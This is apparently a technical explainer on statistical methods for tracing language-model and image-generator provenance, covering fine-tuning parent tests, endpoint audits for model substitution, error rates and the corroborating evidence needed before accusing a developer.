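The threshold for calling two models related must be set before anyone sees the distances, because someone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that counts the suspected model as related. A threshold taken from another collection of models may not work, as Rawat and colleagues found when theirs did not transfer between teachers. Each candidate adds another chance of a false match, so the threshold must become stricter as candidates are added.

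Finally, the investigator needs a rule for when to give no verdict. In Parikh's audit of 96 commercial endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model. On those endpoints, the advertised model typically scored 1.6 natural-logarithm units per question above its best rival, and its lead exceeded 0.47 on 95% of them. On one endpoint advertised as DeepSeek V4 Flash, that model scored 0.25 below its best rival, Qwen 3.8 27B, and in two later runs the best match was Grok 4.5. Giving no verdict when the margin was 0.47 or less in either direction would have avoided naming either Qwen or Grok, but it would also have left about 5% of the genuine matches undecided.

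### A test for fine-tuned models

Nikolic and colleagues built a test of this kind that uses only the first token of each answer:

1. Five language models write incomplete sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. The tester gives the same sentences to the suspect, the candidate parent and the controls, and records each model's most likely next token.
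3. The tester calculates how often the candidate agrees with the suspect, and how often each control does.
4. For each control, a z-test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value. This is the chance of a lead at least this large if the candidate were no closer to the suspect than the control.
5. The tester names the candidate as the parent only if it beats every control after a correction for the number of controls.

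At temperature zero, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models is the rate at which their most likely tokens differ, so the test in effect compares these divergences, although Nikolic and colleagues do not describe it that way.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 450 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 400, 390 and 330. Comparing the candidate with each control gives p-values of 0.012, 0.003 and less than 0.000001. With an overall limit of 5%, the Holm-Bonferroni correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next at most 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the largest at most 0.05. All three pass, so the tester names the candidate as the parent.

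If the closest control agreed on 420 prompts instead, the p-value would be 0.088 and the tester would give no verdict. With the same percentages on 3,000 prompts, the p-value would be 0.0095 and the candidate would pass. The models would be no more alike, but more prompts make a smaller lead detectable. A significant lead therefore shows only that the candidate is closer to the suspect than the controls are, which does not establish descent.

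A second version of the test handles a list of candidate parents. It finds the model closest to the suspect among all the candidates and controls. If that model is a control, the test stops without naming a parent. Otherwise, it tests that candidate against every other model. Choosing the candidate and testing it on the same answers can raise the error rate. If two unrelated candidates were equally similar to the suspect and much more similar to it than the other models were, one or the other would pass a 5% test about 10% of the time.

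### Precision and recall

Nikolic and colleagues tested the second version on two collections from Hugging Face. The first has ten popular models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned descendants of each, as declared by their uploaders. The second has 57 smaller pretrained models, 383 descendants and 148 models with no known parent. Its labels are less certain because the researchers inferred some relationships from names, descriptions or similar weights. In both collections, the pretrained models served as candidates and controls.

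Precision is the share of named parents that are correct, and recall is the share of descendants whose parent the test finds:

| Prompts | Precision, first collection | Recall, first collection | Precision, second collection | Recall, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

At these rates, using 500 prompts would give about 214 correct parents and 11 wrong ones in the second collection, and using 2,000 would give about 295 correct and 26 wrong. Using more prompts identifies more descendants, but it also makes small resemblances between unrelated models significant. With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% in the first collection and 82% in the second. Recall could not have risen much further, because the true parent was the closest model for only 93% of descendants in the first collection and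 89% in the second.

Precision also depends on what share of suspects have a parent on the list. In the first collection all of them do, so it can't show whether the method correctly answers "none of these". In the second, 72% do. In the worst case, all 26 wrong verdicts at 2,000 prompts were about the 148 models without a known parent, which would make the false-positive rate about 18%. If only one suspect in ten had a parent on the list, the same rates would give a precision of about 33%.

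The choice of control models also affects precision. With four controls chosen at random, precision was 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which includes models specialised in subjects such as medicine and coding. A general-purpose control cannot show how often two unrelated coding models agree. Even among the pretrained models in the second collection, agreement averaged 33% but reached 64% between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large.

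Choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with similar accuracy. But prompts chosen this way are not independent random draws, so the statistical guarantee no longer holds. Even with random prompts, the 5% limit accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that fine-tuning erased the resemblance or that the controls were a poor baseline. Nikolic and colleagues can measure those errors only by experiment, and their experiments did not include developers who try to evade detection.

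*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* allows the answer to contain several ancestors or none. Its method tests whether the candidates are equally distant from the suspect model. If they are not, it moves the closest into the answer and tests the rest again. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the answer included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. The guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor, but not the risk of naming an unrelated model. The paper describes such methods as a screening step before more resource-intensive checks.

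### A JSD test for image generators

*Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Ha, Ding and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) combines the JSD with hypothesis tests. The system gives a suspect image generator detailed prompts and uses a general-purpose program to convert each image into numbers that describe its visual features. It then calculates the JSD between the suspect's features and those of each base model in a reference pool. The system uses a hypothesis test to classify the suspect as trained from scratch or fine-tuned from an existing model, and it names a likely base only if the suspect is classified as fine-tuned.

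The team's code release, *Artifacts for: Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), includes 3,000 images from each of eight base models and one fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ha and colleagues evaluated the system on seven widely used models and many fine-tuned variants. They report high accuracy, even with edited images or slightly altered weights. They also traced models from public platforms.

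The two decisions can be made in the same order for text. Asking first whether the suspect has any parent in the pool allows the answer "none of these", which a nearest-neighbour search cannot give. Comparing features instead of raw images addresses a problem that also arises with text. Two generated images are almost never identical, so the JSD between raw images would be near its maximum, as it is for long responses.

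The choice of features transfers less well to language models. A general-purpose program for text would mostly compare meaning and discard useful differences in wording. Counting short answers preserves those differences. A pool of seven or eight base models would also be too small, since even the second collection of Nikolic and colleagues had 57. Many language models share training data, so the pool should include models that were trained separately on overlapping data.

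*CSF* (2026), another test for image generators, shows how to report uncertainty for each candidate. For a model labelled version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, the JSD variant gave a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.809 for a match with the version 1.5 base, and at most 0.015 for each of the other five bases. The version numbers suggest that 1.4 came first, so a confident match can fail to show which model descends from the other.

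### Do two endpoints serve the same distribution?

An auditor can ask the narrower question of whether an endpoint's outputs have the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. Gao and colleagues start by assuming that they do, then look for evidence against it. An inconclusive result therefore favours the provider, just as it favours the suspect in the test of Nikolic and colleagues.

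The auditor measures the MMD between answers from the endpoint and answers from the trusted copy, then repeatedly compares two samples from the trusted copy to see how large the MMD can be by chance. If the endpoint's MMD is larger than 99% of these chance values, the endpoint fails the test at the 1% level.

Gao and colleagues applied this to 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in summer 2024. Since 16-bit weights are common and accepted, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. The researchers tested the two smaller models with three sets of prompts, so they divided the 1% limit by three for each set. Eleven endpoints failed, whereas a 1% error rate would have produced about 0.3 failures if all 31 had been genuine. Auditing an endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than $1.

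Failing the test shows that two models' outputs differ, but not why. The outputs of Perplexity's endpoint for Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, but they looked like less varied versions of the original's answers. Passing is also limited evidence that two models are the same. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as they had to for commercial endpoints, the test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares how models choose software tools, also requires a trusted copy and cannot prove which model is running without access to the weights.

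Parikh used the JSD for a similar test, comparing each endpoint with other providers of the same model. To get a p-value, Parikh shuffled the answers between the two sides 1,000 times and recalculated the JSD each time. The test flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, after a correction meant to hold the expected share of false flags at 5%, or about one of the 22. But 18 of the 22 matched the advertised model better than any other, so they were probably the right models with different settings.

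### False matches in a search

Bruckner's identity test had an equal error rate of 7.3% on 165 models. At that rate, comparing one model with the 164 others would produce about 12 false matches on average, and comparing all 13,530 pairs would produce about 990. Some of these false matches would be pairs of related models, because Bruckner counted any two different models as a non-match, even if they were related.

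A match is therefore less likely to be right if it came from searching many models. Suppose exactly one of the 164 models is the same as the suspect, and all are equally likely beforehand. The test would accept the right one 92.7% of the time, but it would also accept 163 × 0.073 = 11.9 wrong ones on average, so a randomly chosen match would be right only about 7% of the time. If other evidence already gave one named model a 50% chance of being the same as the suspect, a match would raise that to 93%. The closest match in a search is more likely to be right than a random one, but the 7.3% error rate does not show by how much.

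The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false match below 5% across 164 comparisons would require an error rate of 0.05/164, or about 0.03%, for each one. Bruckner's data contain 27,060 comparisons between different models, counting each pair in both directions. Only about eight of these, or four pairs, would fall below a divergence threshold that strict. They would be the closest pairs in the collection and the most likely to be real relatives, so the data cannot establish the threshold reliably.

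A better procedure is to search with one set of probes and then test the leading candidate with new ones. This removes matches that arose from sampling error, but not those that reflect a real resemblance, such as one caused by common training data, because the new probes would find it again.

When Nikolic and colleagues also tested one named candidate at a time, precision rose to almost 100% and recall stayed the same. Part of the improvement came about because they chose the false candidates at random. An accuser would normally name a model that already looked similar, which makes a false match more likely.

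### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Purpose | Evidence from outputs | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | A high rank in a search | Release dates, model sizes and documentation |
| Auditing an endpoint | A test against a trusted copy, with a threshold fixed beforehand | Billed tokens, repeat tests and the provider's explanation |
| Accusing a developer of reusing weights | A test of one named parent with new probes and similar but unrelated controls | The weights, or the original developer's training records |
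| Accusing a developer of distillation | Movement towards one named teacher, compared with students of rival teachers | Request logs, the suspect's training data and dates |

An investigator can accept false matches when choosing which models to investigate. If twelve candidates include the true parent, checking their dates and documentation may quickly rule out most of them. Requiring near certainty at this stage will miss many descendants.

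An endpoint audit needs a controlled error rate, because a false positive could drive customers away from an honest provider. It also needs evidence beyond the answers used for the comparison. Parikh's clearest case was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 known models as a match. Two of three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4. For three test messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly as Gemma 4 endpoints did, while other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21.

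Parikh sent this finding to the provider and to OpenRouter before publishing it. The provider replied that it served Meta's official Maverick release, but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts itself, and within days the endpoint had disappeared from its listings. By contrast, further checks weakened the case against a Kimi K2.5 endpoint. Other providers' copies gave similar answers when Parikh switched their reasoning off, so the mismatch may have come only from that setting.

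Accusing a developer requires the strongest evidence because, as Nikolic and colleagues note, a finding of derivation may lead to legal action. The kind of corroboration needed depends on the accusation. Comparing weights can support a claim that a model was copied, but it cannot rule out distillation. Request logs and release dates can support a claim of distillation, although they don't show what the suspect model learned.

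Training records can help when the suspect model's weights are private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model, or text it generated, is statistically independent of the original developer's training record. If the developer shuffled the training examples at random, a model trained separately on the same texts should show no trace of the shuffled order. The test gives exact p-values under its assumptions, so it can control the false positives that shared training data would cause in a comparison of outputs.

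The match between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3-235B meets only part of this standard. Bruckner found it in a search, and Parikh found it again with different questions, on which Qwen3-235B led the next candidate by a wide margin, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. But Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, and in its report on the successor, Palmyra x6, it names GLM-5.2, which is from a different family. Parikh concludes that the two models answer alike, not that one derives from the other. Comparing Palmyra's weights with Qwen's could provide the missing evidence.
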